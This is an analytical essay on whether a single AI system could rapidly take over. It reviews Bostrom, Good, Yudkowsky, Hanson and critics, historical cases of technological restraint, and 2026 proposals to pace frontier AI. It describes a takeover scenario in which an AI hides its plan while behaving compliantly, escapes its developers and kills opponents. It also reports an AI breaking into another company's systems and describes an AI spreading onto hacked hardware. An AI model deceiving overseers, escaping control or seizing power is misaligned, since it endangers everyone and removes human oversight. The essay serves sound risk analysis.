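# How plausible is a rapid takeover by a single AI system?

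## What is the scenario, and what does "physically possible" leave open?

In a hypothetical rapid takeover, a single artificial intelligence (AI) system improves quickly, surpasses every rival and takes control from people. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have discussed versions of this scenario since the 1960s. It is one of the ways people could lose control of AI, and among the most abrupt.

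No known law of physics forbids a rapid takeover by a single AI system, so the scenario can't be dismissed on those grounds. But many physically possible things never happen, and most of the disagreement is about what else would have to be true for this one to occur.

### The scenario, step by step

The best-known version comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the relevant chapter that the researcher Katja Grace wrote for her online reading group on the book, divides the takeover into four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes more and more useful for improving itself. Second, the AI takes over most of the work of improving itself, and its abilities quickly surpass those of humans. Third, it secretly works out a long-term plan while behaving as its developers would like, and escapes their control if it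 needs to. Fourth, it acts in the open, perhaps starting by killing people so that nobody can oppose it.

Bostrom thought six abilities would matter most to such a system: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He called these "superpowers", and said an AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. In hacking, for example, the system would have to beat all the world's defenders together, with all their tools, which now include other AI systems, and not just the best human hacker.

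A "single" system here means one AI model and all its copies that pursue the same goal, even if there are a million of them. Several different models acting together do not count, and neither does a general or company chief who seizes power with an obedient AI. Forethought's paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists that last case as a separate danger, human takeover. The scenario also requires that neither people nor other AI systems can reverse the system's control.

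"Rapid" means that people become unable to stop AI less than a year after it starts doing AI research without them. Bostrom's "fast takeoff" is much shorter, lasting minutes, hours or days. He called a takeoff of months or years "moderate", though he measured from human-level intelligence. The one-year limit excludes some serious possibilities. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, argues that a system that never ages might do better to be patient. People might also gradually hand over their economic and political roles to AI, without AI ever seizing them.

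### How the idea developed

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, in a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The term now means recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which builds still better AI) in which each gain comes faster than the last, for long enough to far surpass human ability.

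The argument implies that machines would improve, but not how quickly. A machine that can design a better machine might need ten years to design one that is one per cent better. Good also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

In a 1996 online essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, calculated how fast computing could accelerate once AIs do the research. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel quotes the arithmetic in his review article *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), which shares its main title with Bostrom's book. The calculation assumes that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and that AI researchers running on those computers then take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then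 six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has, on paper, doubled infinitely often. Using figures from the time, Yudkowsky arrived at a date of 2021. He has since repudiated parts of the essay. The result depends on each doubling needing the same amount of thought as the one before. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes two years and the growth rate stays the same.

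Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a section on "seed AI". The online forum LessWrong, in *Seed AI*, defines the term as a general AI that repeatedly improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human help. Much of the later emphasis on a single system probably comes from this idea of one program improving itself, since Good had pictured a succession of machines.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the picture in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff use their tools to make better tools and keep the results to themselves until they are ready to take over the world. He argued that anyone who doubts UberTool's plan must explain why it would work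 for a small team of AI minds, or a single one. Yudkowsky preferred to call part of their disagreement "local versus global takeoff". A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it is local if it happens inside one project while the rest of the world stays well behind.

Bostrom's book brought these ideas to a much larger readership. Goertzel found nearly all of its core ideas in Yudkowsky's earlier writing and credited Bostrom with the rigour of an analytic philosopher. The book also established some of the vocabulary. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. A "singleton" is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

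### What an AI system is today

Seed AI was a guess about software that did not exist. Frontier models, the most capable systems now in use, are a different kind of software, and the differences matter for the scenario.

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as text into an output. A training program sets these numbers automatically. In the first stage, it feeds the model enormous quantities of text, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the weights after every error to make the next prediction slightly better. A large run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. In later stages, people rate the model's answers, or a computer checks its solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and the program adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens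 and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar progression in the field's recent advances: GPT-3 showed how much increasing a model's size could achieve, human feedback made ChatGPT possible, and "reasoning models", which work through a problem before they answer, brought further improvements in coding, mathematics and science.

Developers therefore choose the data and the scoring, and training produces the weights. They cannot look up a model's aims in its weights as they could a setting in ordinary software. This is why a model could end up misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) without anyone having made an obvious mistake.

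A finished model is a file, and the chips that trained it can afterwards run a great many copies at once. The copies start out identical, but each works only with the information it is given unless someone connects them. Programmers turn a model into an agent by placing it in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a command, such as a search or code to run. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. An agent can continue for many steps with little human direction, and it can pass parts of the job to other copies.

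To become permanently more capable, a frontier model would have to do more than think hard. Like its developers, it would have to devise a better training method, test it in experiments and train a successor. That takes a lot of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems), most of which sits in data centres that companies own and monitor. The successor would also be a new model, and it might not share the aims of the model that built it. This process is not much like a program rewriting its own source code, which seemed to avoid that problem.

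### Why nothing in physics rules it out

A thing is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone ever builds it. The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, because it is made of ordinary matter and is generally intelligent. Bostrom compared this to early aviation, where birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone had a working aeroplane. He also pointed out that evolution, with no foresight, has produced human-level intelligence at least once. The blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) includes both remarks. A sceptic may hold that brains depend on some process no digital computer can reproduce, but a machine could in principle use that same process.

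Human brains alone do not show that anything can go far beyond human ability, so the argument also relies on the advantages of machines. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles. Data centres can expand in a way that a brain inside a skull cannot. Educating one person takes two decades, and the result can't be copied as software can. A chip's cycle is not equivalent to a thought, so the speed comparison gives no exact ratio, but it would be odd if evolution had happened to stop at the maximum possible intelligence. Goertzel, who rejects much else in Bostrom's book, agrees that the brain looks nowhere near the most intelligent arrangement of matter that known physics allows.

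Evolution shows that intelligence is physically possible, but we can infer little from that about how hard it is to build. Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to produce intelligence by simulating a billion years of evolution, with about 10²⁵ neurons, in a single year. Depending on how detailed each simulated neuron has to be, this would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. Computers were then gaining a factor of ten roughly every 6.7 years, so closing the gap would have taken about 97 to 184 years. That estimate is for the most literal way of copying evolution. Bostrom expected human designers to be far more efficient than blind selection, and developers of frontier models do use different training methods.

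The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect, which Yudkowsky discussed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Anyone who asks how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence must live somewhere it succeeded, so that one success is poor evidence that success is common. It still shows that intelligence is possible, but not that it must be easy to produce.

Whether a superintelligence could take control is a separate question. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed the book, objected to its assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had likened a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asked what follows if the better comparison is an elephant and a mouse. He added that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in their owners' power.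 Members of Grace's reading group argued that people 20,000 years ago could do little of what people can do now, so most of the difference must come from accumulated culture. Another member replied that those same people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The objection from culture has lost some of its force since 2014, because a model trained on a large part of the written record starts with much of what people have accumulated, but Davis's question about the elephant and the mouse is still a good one.

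### Five claims that are easy to run together

Between "no law forbids it" and "it is going to happen" lie several separate claims:

1. The thing is consistent with physics.
2. Someone could learn to make it, with knowledge and resources that people can actually obtain.
3. Someone has reason to make it.
4. Someone makes it.
5. Someone makes it before anything comes along that would stop it.

The first can be true while all the others are false. For example, Goertzel notes that classical thermodynamics allows a person's head to spontaneously reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about it.

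For AI, the third claim needs particular care, because companies have plenty of reason to build very capable systems and almost none to build one that will take control away from them. The scenario therefore requires developers to produce such a system unintentionally while trying to build a profitable one. This may well happen, but whether it does depends on how training works and how careful developers are.

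People usually slide from the first claim to the last by reasoning roughly like this. The laws of physics allow an AI that could take over. Technology keeps advancing, so somebody will eventually be able to build one. There are many developers, and only one of them has to do it. A takeover would be permanent, so it need happen only once. Therefore, it will happen eventually.

"Sooner or later" depends on the assumption that research continues and leaves nothing important undone, which is close to what Bostrom (2009) called the technological completion conjecture. "It takes only one" depends on the assumption that the one is not surrounded by others nearly as strong. Permanent takeovers by two different models are each physically possible, but at most one of them can happen. A lasting safeguard against any takeover is also physically possible, as far as anyone knows. So not every possible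 outcome will eventually happen if some are irreversible. The result depends on which of these comes first, and the laws of physics do not determine the order.

A second shift in meaning concerns the word "intelligence". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds three meanings of it in Bostrom's book: the ability to do everything human minds do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. The intelligence explosion needs the second meaning, since it requires a quantity whose growth drives further growth. The superpowers need the first, and a system with absurd goals is easiest to imagine under the third. The essay concludes that no single meaning makes every step of the argument likely.

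That conclusion is too strong for self-improvement. A commenter on the essay noted that an AI could improve in several abilities at once. Goertzel, following the philosopher David Chalmers, held that a vague concept does no harm as long as technology can keep raising some of the key abilities. One of these is skill at AI research, which researchers can measure without agreeing on what intelligence is. The criticism is stronger against the superpowers, because an AI that excels at designing AI may not excel at persuasion or war, and each of those needs its own evidence.

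### Did Bostrom make this slide?

Goertzel wrote that Bostrom repeatedly moves from "possible" to "quite likely" and their equivalents "without much justification". He pointed to the title of Bostrom's eighth chapter, which is a question about whether doom is the default outcome. In Goertzel's reading, Bostrom argues in that chapter only that doom is plausible. Goertzel also objected to Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, in which humanity has lost the game before anyone notices anything unusual, because this wording presupposes that the AI is hostile.

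Goertzel rejected the high probability of human extinction, but he accepted that superintelligence is very likely possible, that self-improving machines are a very likely route to it, and that such a machine would probably drift from its original goals. He even expected the step from human-level AI to a transformed world to take years rather than decades. His charge therefore bears on whether a system would harm people and has little to do with whether anyone will build one. He also conceded that no sentence in the book states outright that AI from ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone.

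Bostrom states his position cautiously. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," he wrote in the preface, and he explained that he had placed each "might" and "probably" deliberately. The philosopher Gregor Betz reconstructs the central thesis (Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*) as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Bostrom also made claims about likelihood. Davis's *Review of SuperIntelligence* summarises him as holding that human-level AI is very likely to come sooner or later and that vastly greater intelligence would probably follow within a few years. According to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, he also thought a fast or moderate takeoff more probable than a slow one. His reasons included the spare hardware and existing knowledge that a new system could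 use at once, and the feedback that begins when a system contributes more to its own progress than outsiders do. These reasons may be weak, but he did not infer the likelihood from mere possibility.

Goertzel has a better case when he criticizes the book's tone. Near the end, Bostrom compares humanity to children playing with a bomb and writes, "We have little idea when the detonation will occur." He writes there as if the detonation will happen and only its timing is unknown. A reader who remembers that page and forgets the preface will come away with a forecast that Bostrom's argument never established.

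### What else would have to be true

The remedy is to break the scenario into parts. In *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), the historian Michael Bess asks in turn whether strong AI is possible, whether humans will build it, whether the takeoff will be hard or soft, whether one system will dominate, and whether it will be malevolent. Bess expected a gradual, messy approach to human-level AI but thought that accelerating self-improvement could follow, so slow progress up to some point does not settle what happens after it. A rapid takeover by a single system requires six things.

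| Condition | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Built | Someone develops an AI system capable of starting the process. |
| Sudden | Its abilities rise too fast for people to adjust within the year. |
| Self-sustaining | Each improvement helps enough with the next to keep the process going. |
| Far ahead | Rivals neither catch up nor copy the advances in time. |
| Willing | The system has aims that control would serve, and it acts on them. |
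| Able | It wins against people and other AI systems that resist. |

The probability that all the conditions hold is the product of each condition's probability given that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying their separate probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent. With six conditions at 50 per cent each, the chance that all hold is about 1.6 per cent if they are independent, but 50 per cent if they either all hold or all fail.

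Some of these links are strong. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change in capability would tend to produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change. On that view, "far ahead" and "able" depend heavily on "sudden". Rapid change would also give developers less time to discover that a system is misaligned, which links "sudden" to "willing".

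Other links make the scenario less likely. A system that tried to take control too early and failed would put everyone on guard against the next one. Goertzel suggested that a system that insists on successors with its own aims has less freedom in designing them, and could lose to a system that does not care what its successors want. If he is right, the single-minded AI in the scenario would be at a disadvantage against the rivals it has to beat.

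## Do people build everything that is physically possible?

The takeover scenario starts with somebody building a system that could carry it out. People have tended to achieve broad abilities that were physically possible, such as flight and long-distance communication. But they have left many particular machines unbuilt, or built them and then abandoned them, often for reasons that had little to do with physics. A single AI system that surpasses all others is a particular kind of machine, so the fact that it is possible is weak evidence that it will exist.

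### The technological completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the most careful version of the assumption. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

He compared research to pouring sand into a large but finite box, whose volume represents every capability that some technology could provide. Where people pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box eventually fills if they keep pouring, because general progress makes neglected projects easier. Instruments and understanding improve until a tiny effort is enough to finish something that nobody had thought worth pursuing.

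Bostrom did not treat it as certain that people will build everything physically possible. Some capabilities might be too difficult for people ever to reach, and people might never develop some possible technologies even though research in general continues. His weaker version of the claim, that people will eventually obtain most of the important capabilities, is much easier to believe.

Even the strong version of the conjecture doesn't predict when a technology will be built. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives the example of the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up a loom. It appeared in 1733, after about five thousand years of weaving, even though it required no new science. The conjecture also doesn't predict the order of inventions, so it leaves open whether a lasting safeguard or a takeover would come first.

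The conjecture is also about capabilities, not designs. In the 1930s airships carried passengers across the Atlantic. Someone who predicted then that large numbers of people would one day cross oceans by air would have been right, even if they wrongly expected those people to travel in airships. For AI, the capabilities are things like automating research or designing drugs. The conjecture would be just as true if several companies' models provided these between them, or if many specialised tools did so under human direction. It is therefore a reason to expect very capable AI, but not to expect one system far ahead of the rest.

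One could reply that the ability to take over the world is an important capability, so people will obtain it too. Bostrom would answer that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. This is less reassuring for AI than for most technologies, because an AI agent, unlike a bomb, can act without anyone deciding that it should.

### Technologies that people left unbuilt

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects cases in which people held back. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, because of harms that would have fallen on others. The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three such cases in detail, and a colleague drew out the lessons in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

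One example is geoengineering, which includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year at a cost of 1 to 10 billion, but nobody has deployed it. This is not very surprising, since the spraying would take effect within months or years and warming is not yet extremely costly. The small number of experiments is more surprising. Opponents object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but they also oppose the small trials that could test its safety. The subject was close to taboo among climate scientists for decades, until a prominent figure in the field broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers then grew more than twentyfold in two years.

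Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for people to catch the disease by chance, are another example. They might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts' list of such cases, puts the number of lives lost to the delay at between 100,000 and a million. The first covid challenge trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Review boards' incentives help explain this, because people blame a board when someone dies in a trial it approved, but almost never for deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented.

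Nuclear power differs because people did build it on a large scale. At first, each doubling of total capacity reduced construction costs by a constant fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. From about 1970, public opposition and stricter rules slowed construction, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply. AI Impacts says safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Italy banned nuclear power, but France kept building plants, so the technology survived.

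The sums involved make these cases look more impressive than they are. Cheaper energy and earlier vaccines benefit society, but it is unclear how much of that benefit any one company could have captured. Pfizer would have sold about as many doses with or without a challenge trial. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and it expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The sums that companies have since raised support this expectation.

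Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, shows how several causes can combine. A team at the company General Atomics, including the physicists Ted Taylor and Freeman Dyson, worked on it from 1958 to 1965. The ship would have dropped small atomic bombs behind it one after another, and each blast would have pushed against a heavy plate mounted on giant shock absorbers. In 1959 the team flew a small model using conventional explosives. In theory, the full-sized ship could lift thousands of tonnes, far more than any chemical rocket, and Dyson hoped to reach Saturn by 1970.

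The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space made the flights illegal. A launch from the ground would also have spread fallout. NASA had already committed itself to chemical rockets, which were good enough to reach the Moon, and the Defense Department saw no military need for such a large ship. In *Death of a Project*, a 1965 article in the journal *Science*, Dyson blamed NASA, the Defense Department, the supporters of the treaty, and the scientific community as a whole.

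Five kinds of cause account for most of these cases, though they apply to AI to very different degrees.

| Cause | A technology it stopped or slowed | Does it hold back AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Not much so far. Training is very expensive, but investors keep paying for it. |
| Lack of demand | Project Orion | No, for capable AI. Almost nobody wants an AI that takes control. |
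| Better substitutes | Airships | Not for AI in general, but perhaps for a single dominant system. |
| Regulation | Nuclear power in Italy and the United States | Only a little so far. |
| Moral objection | Human challenge trials | Increasingly, but the industry is already large. |

The causes overlap. Nuclear power became expensive in the United States largely because of regulation, which came largely from public fear. Sometimes people are deterred by a rule that does not exist. Maas recounts that nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

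The causes that keep a technology from being developed can also disappear. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then almost disappeared, and have since come back. AI has a similar history. Maas suggests that neural networks, the family of programs that includes today's frontier models, may have arrived decades late because early hardware and funding favoured a rival approach. In the early 1990s the US military research agency DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". A list of abandoned technologies written in 1995 could reasonably have included AI. Many "abandoned" technologies would be taken up again if conditions changed, as Bostrom's picture of the box would lead us to expect.

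Lists of this kind also have a selection problem, which can make restraint look more or less common than it is. AI Impacts looked specifically for cases of restraint, partly by brainstorming and asking around, so its list shows that restraint happens but not how often. Measuring how often would require listing all the tempting technologies of some period without knowing what became of them, then counting how many were abandoned. Maas worries about the opposite error, that cases of restraint are missed. An abandoned proposal for a weapon is easier to forget than a weapon that exists, and may be recorded only in a footnote or not at all. People who do come across one often assume it would never have worked.

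Project Excalibur, an American plan for space lasers powered by nuclear explosions, appears on both AI Impacts' list and Maas's, but it may never have been workable. If so, dropping it was sound engineering judgement and not an example of restraint.

How much restraint is enough also depends on the technology. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. That is better than many people expected at the time, but several countries still have the bomb. With nuclear waste, as AI Impacts points out, two power plants are about twice as bad as one. Preventing some plants therefore reduces the harm. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, a safeguard that stops most developers would not be enough.

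### The closest parallel: machines that copy themselves

The warning that most resembles the AI takeover scenario concerned nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines of molecular size that would build things, including more assemblers, by putting molecules together in a chosen arrangement. Drexler supposed that an assembler could copy itself in a thousand seconds. The number of assemblers would then double 36 times in ten hours, from one to about 68 billion. At that rate they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but they would run out of raw materials long before then.

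Drexler feared that a tough replicator able to feed on ordinary living matter could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. The danger became known as "grey goo". Bacteria show that self-copying molecular machinery is possible, and some of them divide about every twenty minutes. The case for grey goo therefore rested on a working example in biology and a calculation with repeated doublings, as does the case for an intelligence explosion. Forty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone a runaway one.

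AI Impacts lists nanotechnology as a plausible case of people resisting the temptation to build a technology, though it has not investigated the case. Restraint was probably not the main reason that molecular assemblers have not been built. They proved far harder to build than their supporters had hoped, and some chemists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, argued that they could not work at all.

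But Drexler also came to think that the dangerous version was unnecessary. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that a "nanofactory" could provide the cheap, large-scale production people want from nanotechnology. Its tiny tools would stay fixed in place, like machines on a factory floor, and would rely on purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside, so a part that broke loose would be useless. One factory could make the parts for a second, so total capacity could still double again and again.

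Unlike the factory, a runaway replicator would have to move about, find and digest raw materials, power itself and carry complete instructions for building itself. Each of these abilities makes the engineering harder and adds nothing a customer would pay for. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments could and should prohibit such devices. They were more worried about nanotechnological weapons, because somebody would have a reason to build those.

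Drexler later made a similar argument about AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that developers could automate AI research with many separate services, each performing a limited task, without a single agent that improves itself. In this analogy, seed AI corresponds to the runaway replicator and a largely automated laboratory to the nanofactory. Much of the parallel holds. Rapid growth in capability does not logically require one system with aims of its own, and anyone who predicts such a system has to explain why developers would choose that design or drift into it. Today's models also depend on a kind of factory, since they cannot gather chips from their surroundings as a replicator would gather carbon.

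The parallel with nanofactories fails because customers want autonomous AI. Nobody would pay extra for a nanofactory that could move around and supply itself, but companies will pay a great deal for an AI agent that can work alone for days, operate a computer, write software and get round obstacles. A takeover would require similar abilities, so developers have a strong commercial reason to move towards building a system that could take over, even if nobody wants that outcome.

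An engineer also designs a nanofactory part by part and can leave out anything that would let it move around, but developers cannot leave an unwanted aim out of a trained model in the same way. A general-purpose assembler exists only as a design, whereas AI agents are already in use and have already entered systems they should not have. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in July 2026 that its AI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The break-in was very far from a takeover, but there has never been even a small accident with grey goo.

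### Has anyone held back AI?

According to Maas, restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public found it repellent. AI has many developers and profitable uses at every stage. Even so, in 2026 some of those developers began to argue for slowing down.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, says the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Anthropic did not itself stop, but said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that outsiders could verify. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to decide what starts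 a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Anthropic acknowledged that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead. It also acknowledged that the arms-control treaties it used as a model took decades of work. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change who is in front.

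Employees of American frontier companies made a similar case in July in an open letter, which more than 1,300 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. Like Anthropic, they wanted the means to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan discuss the letter in detail in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.

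In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China.

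On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wanted the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He still described a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

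Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of two to three days, though he suspects that the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because only one training run has to wait. The company's researchers and their existing models keep looking for better methods in the meantime, and the next run can use whatever they find.

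A waiting period does more, because it applies again to each new model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers who cannot yet use the newest model can use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses are not independent evidence, since any fault in the shared model would affect both.

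For a rapid takeover, the time between these milestones matters more than their dates. Lifland's medians imply that a 60- to 90-day wait would add very roughly one and a half to three months between the full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all office work. If the whole process would otherwise take eleven months, the delay would help people respond and could push it past the one-year limit. If the process would otherwise take a few weeks, it would still be rapid under the rule. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not.

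Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company has really waited. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. In October, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its share prospectus. The blogger accepts that something in the schedule probably did move, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, so the announcement may not explain the rise, but investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss.

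Governments have stronger tools than voluntary delay. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, an analysis by the legal publication Lawfare described the government's new role as a licensing system in practice. A government can therefore take a frontier model off the market very quickly, but it is less clear that this slows the development of dangerous systems. AI Impacts notes that limits on use held back nuclear power by preventing engineers from learning. It doubts that the same would apply to AI, because a company may be able to make a lot of progress towards a dangerous system while deploying very little.

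The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. The magazine Reason reported in November that the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and even if it did, it would not by itself stop developers in China.

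If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese ones might slow down too, because they would have less to copy. Rivalry with China is the usual argument against an American slowdown, and Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. But the argument assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their present speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American models, methods and published ideas. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

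That leaves room for one country to show some restraint, though perhaps not as much as the AI Futures Project wants. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China. The columnist behind Semafor's *View* saw the group's plan for a joint pause as something of a fairy tale, in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest.

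Commercial and military incentives make a permanent halt to AI research unlikely, so the condition in Bostrom's conjecture will probably hold. But preventing this takeover would not require one. Amodei thinks no company should let models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding, but he distinguishes this from the ordinary use of AI in research, which companies have relied on for years. His distinction resembles Phoenix and Drexler's proposal to prohibit replicators but allow factories.

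The limit would be harder to maintain in AI. Hardly anyone has a reason to build a replicator, but a company might gain on its rivals each time it let its models do a little more research unsupervised. Anthropic's 14-day rule already exempts work on safety and alignment, and the company decides which work qualifies.

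## How would a system capable of this be built?

Nobody has yet stopped AI development for long, so somebody may well build a system that could take over. How they build it affects the rest of the scenario. A system that fits on one computer could appear almost anywhere without warning, while one that needs several power stations' worth of electricity could come only from a handful of companies that governments already watch.

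There are three main accounts of how advanced AI might be developed. In the oldest, a small team discovers a new principle and writes a compact program. Yudkowsky held this view in 2008, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a newer version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). In the second, a large company's models gradually take over its research, as in the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). In the third, from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), AI develops into many limited services, and nobody needs to build a unified agent.

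| | Small program | Large company | Many services |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must people invent? | A new kind of learning algorithm | A series of better training methods, which AI increasingly finds | Nothing in particular, since automation spreads task by task |
| What does it cost? | Perhaps one gaming graphics card | Tens of billions of dollars a year | A lot in total, but many developers share it |
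| Who would notice? | Almost nobody | The company, some officials and probably foreign spies | Customers and competitors |
| Does one system naturally dominate? | Yes, if the first one acts quickly | Perhaps, but a few rivals stay close | No |

### A small program and a new idea

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected an AI to outpace everything else within weeks or even hours, and he thought it would need very little hardware. Hanson and Yudkowsky record his guess that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, or perhaps on one from 1996, though he admitted that there were "no real numbers behind it". He reasoned that evolution had designed the brain badly. Neurons are so slow that the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel to finish anything in time, whereas he thought a good program on a fast chip could do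 the same thinking in sequence with much less hardware.

On this view, researchers lacked the insights needed to build such a system. In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky estimated that about ten important ideas were still needed. A working program that needed more hardware could rent it or break into poorly defended computers. He contrasted our ancestors' brains, which grew fivefold over five million years, with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

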